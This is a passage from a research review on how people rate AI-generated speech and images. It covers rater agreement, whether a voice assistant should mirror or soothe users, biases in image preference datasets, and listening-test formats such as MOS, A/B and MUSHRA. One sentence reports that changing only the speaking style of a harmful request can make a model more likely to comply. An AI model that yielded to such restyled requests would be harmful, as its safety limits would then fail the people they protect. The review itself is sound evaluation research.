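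The raters were 18 native Mandarin speakers, all graduate students who had studied emotion in speech and co-authored the paper. They could read the surrounding story while they listened. They described the emotion in their own words, noted features such as rhythm, sighs and the sound of a telephone line, and scored the delivery from 0 to 5.

A score below 1 means the delivery contradicts the story badly enough to disrupt understanding or immersion. Between 2 and 3, the delivery is broadly right but the emotion, melody or emphasis is inconsistent. Above 4, everything fits and the performance is convincing. The researchers asked raters for one overall judgment, not a sum of scores for separate features.

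Before the main work, all 18 audiobook raters scored the same 14.8 minutes of audio and received feedback to align their standards. Their appropriateness scores on this material had an ICC of .87, far above the .312 for a single listener in the study by Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly. The tasks were very different, though, and the audiobook raters had shared training. Their agreement shows that trained people can apply one standard for a fitting performance, but listeners from another culture or without the training might apply a different one.

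Wang and colleagues also trained an automatic judge on these ratings and varied how much of the story it received. With only the target line, its scores correlated at 0.61 with the human scores. With 15 lines of context, the correlation rose to 0.72. The story helps, but the judge could predict much of the rating without it. Raters are probably responding partly to good acting in general, because a wooden performance suits very few scenes. The experiment compared versions of a model, so it can't show how much people's ratings would change if they heard the line alone.

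It is also easier to decide how an audiobook reader should sound than how a voice assistant should. The reader has to express a character's feelings and intentions, which the text helps to determine. An assistant replies to a user who has their own feelings, and recognising that the user sounds angry doesn't settle how the assistant should sound.

### Does the reply suit the speaker?

In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) studied replies of this kind. They had a language model write sentences whose words reveal little about the speaker's mood, then used TTS software to produce each one in two contrasting tones. For example, a user says, "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house." In the sample replies, the assistant celebrates the new shops if the user sounds happy, but sympathizes and asks what worries them if they sound angry. When another user says the assistant has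 outdone itself with its answers, the assistant should thank them if the praise is sincere and ask what went wrong if it is sarcastic.

Three experts listened to each request and reply and scored the fit from 1 to 5. They first did some practice annotation to align their use of the guideline, and the researchers discarded items on which all three gave different scores. The guideline asks for a friendly, considerate assistant with high emotional intelligence. These are its main rules for emotion and sarcasm, in shortened form:

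| Score | Examples from the guideline |
|---|---|
| 5 | Sharing a happy user's joy, comforting a sad user, or answering sarcasm with reassurance or a request for clarification |
| 4 | Suitable words in a tone that adds nothing |
| 3 | Mechanical empathy, or a happy or sad reply to a neutral question |
| 2 | A flat reply to a sad question, or treating an angry user as fearful |
| 1 | A cheerful reply to a sad user, or thanks for a sarcastic compliment |

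The guideline covers both words and delivery, and the results suggest that the words mattered more. The researchers had a language model write suitable replies to the emotional requests, then had four TTS systems read them aloud. The experts gave the most expressive system an average of 4.65, and the lowest-scoring system, which tended to sound flat or neutral, still averaged 3.80. Three speech-to-speech models that composed their own replies averaged between 2.4 and 2.7. These models often gave much the same answer to both tones, which could earn a 5 for one tone and a 1 for the other.

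Another test supports the same conclusion. A language model scored the replies from written information alone. When that information included the user's tone but nothing about the voice of the reply, the model's scores had an average correlation of 0.757 with the experts' scores. Adding a label for the reply's emotion lowered the correlation to 0.731, while adding a description of the reply's tone raised it to 0.776.

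Yang and colleagues offer a plausible reason for this difference. An emotion label such as "sadness" describes the speaker's state, while words such as "apologetic" or "reassuring" describe an attitude toward the listener. A voice can be reassuring without being happy, sad or angry, so a standard list of emotions has no good label for it. The three correlations are fairly close, but the pattern fits the audiobook and similarity studies, where emotion labels also did not capture everything people judged.

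Ten listeners from outside the project then rated a smaller sample. They had not seen the guideline and scored only how naturally the two clips fitted together. They gave the same three speech-to-speech models between 3.5 and 4.0 on emotional requests, more than a point above the experts' scores. The researchers suggest that untrained listeners miss subtle mismatches and that ordinary users may be more tolerant. Perhaps the listeners noticed the neutral replies and didn't mind them. The samples differed too, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

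### Should an assistant mirror or soothe the user?

Under the guideline, the assistant's emotional response depends on the user's tone but doesn't always match it. The assistant shares a happy user's feelings, comforts a sad user, and reassures a sarcastic one or asks what they meant. The guideline also says that with a sad user "the agent should be sad and empathic", which isn't quite the same as offering comfort, because a voice that sounds as miserable as the user may not comfort them well.

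Other rubrics contain similar judgments about good manners:

- In Meta's comparison form, raters read that the assistant "should match the user's perceived emotional state" and avoid sounding too cheerful, lethargic or disrespectful.
- *EmoOmni* (2026) reserves full marks for a reply whose emotional intensity matches the user's. A polite but flat reply gets half marks as "safe but cold".
- *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) has an automatic judge consider whether a reply validates the user's feelings and offers "positive emotional value" without being insincere.
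- *EmoS* (2026) treats empathy as a "buffer" when a customer is furious about a late parcel. The best sample reply apologises in a sincere, slightly slow voice and arranges faster delivery. The next best sounds mechanical, but it also leaves out the faster delivery, so the example doesn't show how much the tone is worth.

It makes sense to reward an assistant for responding to tone, because the same words can be praise or a complaint, and an assistant that misses the difference will give a useless answer. The ten outside listeners in the ParaS2S study also liked replies that took tone into account, and they had not read the guideline, so they were not simply applying its rules. They gave 4.30 to a model trained to respond to tone, compared with 2.70 for the same model before training and 3.23 for a system that worked only from a transcript.

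But the trained model also chose better words, so its success doesn't show that its voice should copy the user's mood. An assistant that matched an angry caller's intensity could easily make the argument worse. Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Sympatheia*, explicitly reject simple mirroring. They trained a voice assistant to answer sadness with gentle reassurance and anger with "grounded validation", which means acknowledging the complaint and staying steady. Listeners rated the emotional fit of its replies at 3.86 out of 5, versus 2.23 for the original model. Neither system was designed to mirror, so the difference again shows a benefit from training on emotional replies.

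Some evidence suggests that people care more about being understood than about being copied. In *Listening and Mirroring* (2026), participants talked about personal experiences with an AI counsellor in virtual reality. Their ratings of its empathy depended mainly on whether it responded to what they had said, and less on whether it imitated their body language. The study concerned movement, so its findings may not apply to tone of voice.

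A soothing voice can be the wrong choice. A caller who is angry about a wrong bill may want a correction more than a gentle voice, and someone who describes a gas leak needs short, firm instructions. Meta's rubric for wording gives higher scores to concise, directive speech in an emergency. A rubric that rewarded only warmth and emotional intensity would give the right reply a lower score.

An assistant can also misread the user. Suppose its words would suit either mood and it has to choose a tone. Under the ParaS2S guideline, the right emotion earns 5 and the opposite emotion earns 1. If the assistant reads the mood correctly with probability p, an expressive reply earns on average

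5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

A neutral delivery of suitable words scores 4, so an expressive tone is worth the risk only if the assistant chooses the right one more than 75% of the time. But under the guideline, a flat reply to a sad question scores 2, and if raters apply that rule instead, the threshold drops to 25%. A system trained on their scores will therefore display emotion much more readily if raters give a neutral voice 2 rather than 4.

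Some researchers think that parts of an assistant's behaviour should stay the same whatever the user's emotion. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) describes two lines of research, one on adapting to the user's emotion and the other on staying unaffected by it. Staying unaffected matters in practice because earlier studies found that changing only the speaking style of a harmful request can make a model more likely to comply. The two aims are compatible if the assistant adjusts its manner but not its facts or safety rules. Researchers testing this also need to check whether the model detected the emotion, since a model that missed it would appear just as steady.

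ParaS2S's guideline also calls for different swimwear or perfume suggestions depending on whether the user's voice sounds male or female, and a suggestion aimed at the other sex can receive the lowest score. A correct guess may spare the user a question. But the voice doesn't reveal whom the user is shopping for or what they like, and an assistant that asks first may score lower than one that guesses correctly.

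The evidence supports asking raters whether a reply takes the user's tone into account, but it doesn't support a general instruction to mirror that tone or soothe the user. The raters in the ParaS2S and Meta comparisons were also judging replies to somebody else. An onlooker may admire a sympathetic apology that the angry customer finds slow and irritating. Researchers could test this by having people make requests about their own problems and rate the replies, then comparing their scores with those of outside listeners.

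## What are viewers judging when they compare two generated images?

A choice between two images reflects at least five judgments. Prompt match is whether the image shows what the user asked for, including the right number of things in the right places. Defects are mistakes in the picture, such as a hand with six fingers. Realism is how closely the image resembles a photograph of a possible scene. Composition and style cover framing, light and colour. Viewers also prefer some subjects to others, so a person who loves dogs may pick the picture with the dog.

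These qualities overlap. A sixth finger, for example, is a defect that also makes a picture less realistic. The terms overlap too, since some researchers use "fidelity" for prompt match and others use it for realism. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes human preferences as a mixture of image quality, prompt match and taste, and attributes much of the noise in preference data to this mixture.

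### When the more faithful image loses

Suppose the prompt is "a plain, tired baker holding three loaves", and a generator produces these two images:

| Quality | Image A | Image B | Better image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt match | Plain, tired baker with three loaves | Handsome, rested baker with two loaves | A |
| Defects | None | Six fingers on one hand | A |
| Realism | Looks like a snapshot | Skin is too smooth | A |
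| Composition and style | Flat light, cluttered kitchen | Golden light, clear focus | B |
| Liking | The rater doesn't care for it | The rater likes the face | B |

The rater picks B. The preference pair contains the prompt, the two images and the choice of B, but nothing about the loaves or the hand.

A preference label doesn't record why an image won. If, to use made-up numbers, A's advantages are worth 1 point to the rater and B's are worth 2, B leads by 1 point and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 73% chance of winning. An image that was slightly better than its rival on all five qualities, for a total lead of 1 point, would also have a 73% chance, and the label would look the same. Training on that label with DPO would make the whole of image B more likely, including the sixth finger.

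Comparing more pairs of images helps show which qualities matter to viewers if those qualities vary separately. If some images of plain-looking bakers in dull light also show six fingers, viewers will prefer similar images with normal hands, and a reward model can learn that extra fingers lower an image's score. But if one generator always draws both better-looking people and better hands than another, no number of labels will show which of the two affected viewers' choices.

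Sometimes no single score can describe a viewer's choices. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, point out that preferences can run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. This can happen when a viewer weighs several qualities. Suppose the viewer always picks the image that is better on two of these three:

| Image | Prompt match | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
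| X | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Y | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Z | Worst | Best | Middle |

A viewer's preferences can be circular if they judge images on prompt match, realism and beauty and choose the one that wins on two of the three. Image X might beat Y on prompt match and realism, Y beat Z on prompt match and beauty, and Z beat X on realism and beauty. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three images the same score and predicts even odds for every pair, although the viewer always makes the same choice. Hu and colleagues got better images from a training method that allows for circular preferences, but this doesn't show how often real viewers have them.

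### Which qualities go with the overall choice?

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare about 30 pairs of images each. For every pair, the rater gave an overall preference and compared the images on six qualities, using a five-step scale. Raters could mark a quality as not relevant, for instance style when the prompt didn't ask for one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two multimodal models from 2024, then judged the same pairs. The last two columns of the table give the correlation between each model's answers and the raters'.

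| Quality | What raters compared | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | Which image looks better | 0.376 | 0.338 |
| Composition | Location and number of things in the prompt | 0.467 | 0.397 |
| Style | Style and colour details | 0.337 | 0.336 |
| Artifacts | Stray sparkles and unfinished patches, but not deformed objects | 0.349 | 0.361 |
| Anatomy | Correct shape of bodies and objects | 0.398 | 0.390 |
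| Object adherence | Presence of the objects in the prompt | 0.501 | 0.467 |
| Overall | Which image is better | 0.461 | 0.407 |

The raters' overall choices correlated strongly with every quality except object adherence, which had little relation to them. Aesthetics had one of the strongest correlations. Claude's and GPT-4o's overall choices were also related to aesthetics, but Claude's correlated strongly with object adherence as well. GPT-4o's judgments of the six qualities were almost unrelated to each other, whereas people who preferred one image's composition usually preferred its objects too.

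People may still care whether an image shows what they asked for. The correlation could be weak because most images had the right objects, as with mispronunciation in Meta's speech ratings. The raters also hadn't written the prompts, so they had no stake in the result.

The contrast between people and models may partly come from how the questions were presented. Raters answered all seven on one screen, and someone who likes an image may rate it higher on all of them. The models received a separate request for each quality, so one answer was less likely to influence the next.

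Using AI researchers as raters seems to have mattered less. Parthasarathy and colleagues had college students rate some of the same pairs, and the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.88.

A separate test of anatomy shows a clearer difference. The researchers rendered images of a 3D human body, half of them with joints bent in impossible ways. A human evaluator sorted 78.2% of the images correctly, while GPT-4o sorted 51.6% and Claude 52.0%, about the same as guessing. The models tended to label energetic poses, such as a player kicking a football, as impossible. Newer models may well do better.

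### Does an attractive face pass for a better image?

In the baker example, a handsome face outweighs mistakes elsewhere in the picture. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested whether this happens. In the study, 47 people ranked sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Participants then rated how attractive each face was.

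The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so a generator's mistakes couldn't affect the result. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other, both when asked about quality (p = .0018) and when asked about aesthetic preference (p = .0006), though the tendency was weaker with the quality wording (p = .028). They rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings.

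The researchers also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. When they matched less attractive real faces with more attractive generated ones, the generated faces led by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 points, or about 52% of comparisons. The difference in attractiveness was much larger in the first simulation, so the two leads aren't directly comparable. Still, a generator could apparently rank higher on such a leaderboard by producing more attractive faces.

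### Who chose the images, and what were they told?

Instructions vary as much across the main preference datasets as they did in that experiment. Kirstain and colleagues simply told Pick-a-Pic users to click the image they personally preferred. They recruited more than 6,000 participants through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit.

Because the users wrote their own prompts, they could judge an image against what they had in mind, including details they hadn't typed. Friends and colleagues of the researchers, who couldn't do this, scored 68.0% when they tried to predict the users' choices, compared with 56.8% for random answers. Pick-a-Pic therefore records whether an output satisfied the person who asked for it, information that the studies of voice assistants mostly lacked.

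The disadvantage is that the researchers had little control over what people submitted. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Human Preference Score v2* that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples use prompts that occur more than 50 times, although these are only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. Kirstain and colleagues gave repeated prompts less weight when they trained their own scoring model, PickScore, but anyone else who uses the data has to make the same correction.

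Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators for *ImageReward* through a data-labelling company. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of requests people typed into an image generator. Annotators first rated each image from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, and ticked boxes for problems such as distorted bodies. They then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt, which produced 136,892 pairs of compared images.

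When the qualities conflict, the ImageReward handbook usually ranks fidelity (realism and freedom from errors) and harmlessness above prompt match. Prompt match comes first only if one image clearly fits the text better and is just slightly worse in the other respects. A trained annotator should therefore choose the plain baker, who has normal hands and the right number of loaves. But the definition of fidelity also covers whether objects are aesthetically pleasing, so even this separate rating mixes accuracy with beauty.

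The second Human Preference Dataset (HPDv2), by Wu, Hao and colleagues, has 798,090 choices by contractors. It also started from DiffusionDB, where 15% of the prompts name the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% mention the art website ArtStation. The team used ChatGPT to rewrite the prompts as plain sentences with fewer style words, which made them easier to judge but sometimes changed the request. One user wanted a portrait of the actor Robert Redford as the Star Wars character Jacen Solo, but ChatGPT's version left out Redford. The images were generated from the new prompt, so no image could lose a comparison for omitting him.

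*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the HPDv2 annotators also put image quality ahead of prompt match when ranking images. So in both ImageReward and HPDv2, each project's rules partly determined how much prompt match counts. A reward model trained on either dataset learns those rules along with the annotators' tastes.

### What came after the 2023 datasets

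Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPDv2 all date from 2023, and most of their images come from generators that are now obsolete. Cheng Xian and colleagues warn that preference data may stop working when developers move to a newer generator, because the old pairs show mistakes and styles that the newer one doesn't produce. Researchers still use the old data. Hu and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic in 2026, although they applied it to older generators.

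*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest successor, HPDv3, which contains 1.17 million choices and 1.08 million images from three sources. The team ran HPDv2's prompts through newer generators, collected choices that users of the image service Midjourney had made among four images generated from their own prompts, and added 57,759 high-quality photographs from the internet. A model captioned each photograph and generators used the caption as a prompt, so annotators could compare the results with the real picture.

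The photographs are supposed to show how good an image can be, but the team selected them using a narrow measure of quality. It scored the candidates with an automatic aesthetic predictor and kept the top 10% in each category. HPDv2 had already supplied about 28,000 photographs that were more ordinary, but the new ones all have high aesthetic scores. A reward model trained on them could learn to associate realism with beauty, and then give a lower score to a realistic picture of a drab kitchen. The photographs also have an advantage in prompt match, because the prompts were written to describe them.

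New annotators for HPDv3 had to agree with a group of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. This should keep out careless raters, but it also keeps out careful people whose taste differs from the artists'. For its reward model, the team then dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed a lot, so HPDv3 is better suited to learning widely shared preferences than where tastes differ.

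### Datasets that keep the qualities apart

Other projects collect more than a choice between two images. In RichHF-18K (2024), annotators mark the faulty regions of an image. *MagicMirror* (2025) sorts defects into types instead, on the grounds that marking a region doesn't show what is wrong with it. Its labels first record whether an image has any defect, then distinguish anatomy from attributes such as colour and proportion, and finally name specific faults such as a deformed hand.

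*Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026) combines the two approaches in GenBlemish-27K. For each defect, several annotators gave a location, a category and a short description. The dataset has 27,507 marked regions in 6,025 images. If annotators marked the baker's sixth finger this way, a developer could penalise the hand without penalising the golden light.

*HandEval* (2025) instead uses training pairs that share the same background and pose and differ only in the quality of the hands, so a preference can't be due to a prettier face.

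Separate scores are also useful in image editing, where a user supplies a picture and an instruction such as "remove the car". *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EditReward-Data, a dataset built from 9,557 such tasks. For each task, trained annotators scored seven edited versions from 1 to 4 on two qualities. Instruction following covers whether the edit does what the user asked and changes nothing else. Visual quality covers plausibility, defects and beauty. The scores produced more than 200,000 preference pairs.

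Suppose one edit scores 4 for instruction following and 2 for visual quality, and another scores 2 and 4. Their totals are equal, but they have different strengths. EditReward enters such a tie into the training data twice, once with each image as the winner, and reports smoother training as a result. But if the reward model compares the images by one combined score, the two entries cancel out, and it learns to predict a 50% chance of each image winning, as it would from an ordinary tie. The difference between the edits is preserved only if the two scores stay separate.

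Cheng Xian and colleagues isolate prompt match without asking anyone to compare images. They take a picture with an accurate caption and use a language model to make the caption false, for example by changing "inside" to "outside". They then train the generator to associate the picture with the true caption rather than the false one. This makes training data for prompt match easy to produce, but it can't teach a generator which of two accurate pictures people would prefer.

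### What a quick look misses

Many defects are small. In GenBlemish-27K, each marked region is a circle with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height, which is about 0.8% of the area of a square image. The average image has 4.6 marked regions, which together cover less than 4% of it even if none overlap. The marks have a fixed size and the researchers were looking for defects, so these figures may not describe typical images. But they suggest how a viewer could look at the whole image and still miss its defects.

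Hands are the most common place for defects in generated images. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares five collections of defective images and finds that hand problems are the most frequent label in all of them, with shares from 23.7% to 63.0%. *HandEval* notes that hands often remain flawed even when the overall quality of an image is high. This is a problem for preference data because viewers have less reason to inspect the fingers when the rest of the picture looks good.

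There is little direct evidence about viewing time. Mannering and colleagues found that participants who took longer over the survey were less swayed by attractive faces, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. Even a significant result could have meant only that careful people are both slower and harder to sway. The researchers also describe an earlier experiment in which people briefly saw real faces and had to say which were AI-generated. The more attractive a face was, the more likely people were to judge it real.

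Dataset builders have tried to slow people down a little. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who made choices unreasonably fast. ImageReward's annotators had to rate every image before ranking any, which Mannering and colleagues suggest may have drawn attention to image quality. A better test of whether viewing time affects choices would use pairs in which one image has a badly drawn hand, show them to one group for two seconds and another for thirty, and compare how often each group rejects that image.

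### Whose taste do the choices reflect?

A dataset of a million choices can come from very few people. Of HPDv2's 57 contractors, 50 were labellers and the rest checked their work. If the labellers shared the training images equally, each ranked about 2,150 sets of four, which gives nearly 13,000 pairwise choices per person. Only seven of the 57 were in the oldest age group, 35 or above. Wu and colleagues call the annotators experts in a table that compares datasets, but say elsewhere that they were ordinary people without special training in art. The published profile gives their gender, age, education and employment, but not their nationality or ethnicity.

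Of ImageReward's annotators, 95.8% had at least a college-level education. Their handbook gives a person eating noodles with their hands as an example of an image that fails on fidelity. Marking down such images helps catch a generator's mistakes, but it also treats table manners as a matter of accuracy.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined how the winning images depict people. They took pairs from HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic in which one image showed a man and the other a woman, and sorted them by activity, such as baking or reading. In HPDv2, the image of the man won more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, the image of the woman won more often for 11 of 18.

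These counts are weaker evidence than they may seem. If each activity were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would happen about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time. Individual activities could still show a real preference, since each covers many pairs. But viewers may have been responding to a difference in image quality, or to a prompt that called for a man or a woman.

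White people appeared in 43% of the preferred images in HPDv2 and 40% of those in Pick-a-Pic, more than any other group. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a strong preference for White people. The same percentages could also arise without any preference, because image generators produce images of White people more often. *BAFIS* (2026) found this in every image model it tested, using job-related prompts in English and German. If 43% of all the images showed White people and raters ignored ethnicity, about 43% of the preferred images would show White people too. Testing for a preference requires comparing the preferred images with the rejected ones.

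Pick-a-Pic is also skewed towards sexual content. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) reports pornography, sexualised images of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material in random samples of the dataset, despite a keyword filter. In the prompts it examined, users hadn't explicitly asked for such material, but generators produced it and users chose it. In tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, adjusting images to raise their PickScore increased the rate of sexual or otherwise unsafe images by an average of 19% for women and 7% for men.

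The same researchers gave reward models sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. The models trained on ImageReward's data and HPDv2 generally ranked images of White people highest. After the researchers adjusted images to raise either model's score, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as White, although the prompts didn't mention race.

Some of this bias may come from the networks the reward models were built on rather than from the raters. The HPDv2 model started as the caption-matching network CLIP, which generally ranked images of Black people last. To find out how much the raters contribute, researchers could show people the same matched images and ask which is better. If people choose evenly but the reward model doesn't, collecting more preferences from a broader group of raters won't be enough to fix the bias.

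## How does the way of asking change the answer?

A developer with a brisk and a slow reading of "Your flight has been cancelled" can ask listeners to score each clip, to choose one, or to say how much better one is. The winner can depend on the question, even when listeners' opinions are the same. Suppose six of ten listeners find the brisk clip slightly better and four find the slow clip much better. In an A/B test, the brisk clip wins with 60% of the votes. If "slightly better" counts as 1 point and "much better" as 3, the slow clip wins by an average of (4 × 3 − 6 × 1)/10, or 0.6 points. An airline might use the votes if it wants to please most callers, or the average if it wants to avoid a voice that many callers dislike.

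### One clip at a time

In a mean opinion score (MOS) test, listeners rate single clips, so adding a system requires only ratings of that system's clips. But the scores depend heavily on details of the test, so they don't measure the quality of the voice alone.

*Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed speech papers from 2021 and 2022. Most didn't report the scale's labels, its steps or the instructions to listeners, and it was often unclear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality. The team then ran several tests on the same clips, changing only the scale steps and whether listeners were told to rate quality or naturalness. Both changes moved the scores of some systems. A clean but robotic voice might get a 5 for quality and a 2 for naturalness, and a listener torn between 4 and 5 will give a different answer if the scale allows 4.5.

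In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) tested four instructions for raters. They used 200 clips, made by having three TTS systems and a person each read the same 50 sentences. A separate group of nine Americans rated all the clips under each instruction.

| Instruction | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Person | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
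| Rate naturalness (one-word labels) | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 | 32 |
| Rate naturalness (labels explained) | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 | 43 |
| Rate distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 | 52 |
| Rate naturalness, considering fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 | 52 |

VITS came first, second or last among the three systems, depending on the instruction. With nine raters per group, the smaller reversals could be due to chance, but the gap between 3.98 and 2.95 is hard to explain by chance. VITS probably produces clean audio with a less convincing delivery, so it does best when listeners focus on distortion.

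A score also depends on what else is in the test. Listeners tend to use the whole scale however good the clips are, which researchers call range-equalizing bias. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi took 187 systems that listeners had already rated together and ran new tests on smaller and smaller groups of the best ones. The smallest group was the top 11, five of which were recordings of people. None of the clips from those 11 had received a 1, the lowest score, in the original test, but many did once the weaker systems were gone, and one system's score fell by 1.28 points.

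The smaller test was better at separating good systems. Of the 55 pairs, 25 showed statistically significant differences, compared with two in the original ratings. So a narrow range of quality makes small differences easier to detect, but also makes them look bigger.

Adding better systems to a test can also lower the other systems' scores. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate leading systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis competition, alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. The team followed this with four experiments in *The Limits of the Mean Opinion Score for Speech Synthesis Evaluation*. According to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the research centre that led the work, both better and worse systems in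 a test affected the scores of the others.

Comparing a new voice's score with one from an older paper is therefore unreliable. Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The tests differed in many ways, so the decline doesn't measure range-equalizing bias or show that the software got worse.

### Comparing two clips directly

In an A/B test, the same listener compares both voices, so they don't need their own standard for what counts as a 4 out of 5. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives another reason to use A/B tests. When synthetic voices are nearly as good as recordings, two clips can have different faults and still deserve the same score.

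A paired comparison shows which of two voices listeners prefer, but not whether either is good. The number of pairs also grows quickly as systems are added, since n systems make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten systems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Organisers have to balance the order of the clips because of recency bias.

In a graded comparison, listeners rate how much better or worse one clip is than another. *TTSDS2* (2025) describes a version called comparison MOS (CMOS), in which listeners choose a whole number from −3 (A is much worse) to +3 (A is much better). This distinguishes a slight preference from a strong one, although one listener may call a clip "slightly better" when another would call it "better".

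*MOS vs. AB* (Camp, Kenter and colleagues, 2023) tested how consistent each format's results are when a test is repeated. The team selected 40 comparisons from a year of Google's listening tests, each consisting of a direct comparison of two voices and a separate MOS test for each voice. They then reran all the tests with the same clips and questions. The results of the direct comparisons had a correlation of 0.975 between the two runs, while the differences between the two voices' MOS results had a correlation of only 0.835.

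MOS scores for single voices were repeatable, with a correlation of 0.956. But the two voices in a comparison were usually close in quality, so the difference between their scores was small and included the errors in both. When the researchers paired voices at random, the differences were larger and their correlation rose to 0.945. Rank correlations also favoured direct comparison, but less clearly. Google's "AB" test used a seven-point graded scale, so the study supports graded comparison more directly than a simple choice between A and B.

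The formats sometimes agree. In *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024) reused clips from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and concluded that MOS, A/B and best-worst scaling (picking the best and worst clips from a small set) were broadly equally valid. Listeners seemed to like best-worst scaling less than MOS, though MOS may not have been the fastest or easiest format for them.

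Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. Each expert judged one of three types of painting. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons than from scores. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores.

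The comparisons took about 108 hours in total, or roughly 7.2 hours per expert, while the scores took about 7 hours, or 28 minutes per expert. One expert's comparisons produced a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' scores took about 1.4 hours and correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. The correlations aren't strictly comparable because they are measured against different rankings, but a team with a fixed budget could do better by having more people give scores.

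### Several clips beside a reference

In a MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor) test, the listener hears several versions of the same sentence, rates each on a slider from 0 to 100, and can replay a recording labelled as the reference. The unlabelled versions include the systems under test, a hidden copy of the reference, and an anchor, a deliberately poor sample such as a muffled copy. The hidden reference should score near 100 and the anchor should score low. Under the usual rule, organisers discard the ratings of any listener who gives the hidden reference less than 90 on more than 15% of the items.

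The method works well for codecs, which compress speech for transmission. A codec is supposed to reproduce the original recording, so any audible difference is a fault. In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025), experts and paid online listeners rated four codecs. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.95 with those of listeners from Prolific and at 0.89 with those of listeners from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

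A TTS system doesn't have a single correct output. A person's reading of the flight announcement is only one good version, and a synthetic voice could do it better. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) analyzed 246,000 ratings from 492 listeners, who judged three systems in Hindi and Tamil, and found that the human reference unduly influenced the ratings. This is called reference-matching bias. A listener may rate a synthetic clip lower because it differs from the reference, even if it sounds just as good.

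The study proposes no longer telling listeners which clip is the human reference, so that a synthetic clip has a fairer chance of scoring higher. It also proposes giving them a detailed scoresheet, which reduced the variation between raters.

The rule for discarding listeners has a similar flaw, because it can remove people who honestly prefer the synthetic voice. Chiang and colleagues show how much such a filter can matter, although they used MOS. They first had 90 online workers choose the more natural clip in ten pairs, each with one human and one synthetic reading. More than half the workers showed no consistent preference for the human. With ordinary worker qualifications, FastSpeech 2 had scored 3.70 and Tacotron 2 3.61. The scores were 3.17 and 3.51 when participation was limited to the 29 workers who had chosen the human more than 70% of the time. The filter probably removed careless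 workers, but it may also have removed attentive ones who liked the synthetic readings.

Researchers disagree about how far MUSHRA solves the problems with MOS. ADAPT's summary recommends it as a more robust alternative until there is something better. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a true MUSHRA test for TTS doesn't exist because there are no anchors, so the scores are relative, as in MOS. Earlier experiments found that scores changed with the proportion of good and bad samples even in audio tests with fixed anchors. MUSHRA is useful for comparing several voices in one sitting, but a score of 80 in one test may not mean the same as 80 in another.

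### Should raters be able to declare a tie?

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) describes three ways to ask raters about generated images. Raters can answer "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" on a five-point scale, mark each word of the prompt as aligned or not, or choose between two images. In the baker example, marking words would show that the more attractive image failed on "plain", "tired" and "three", while a score would show only that something was wrong.

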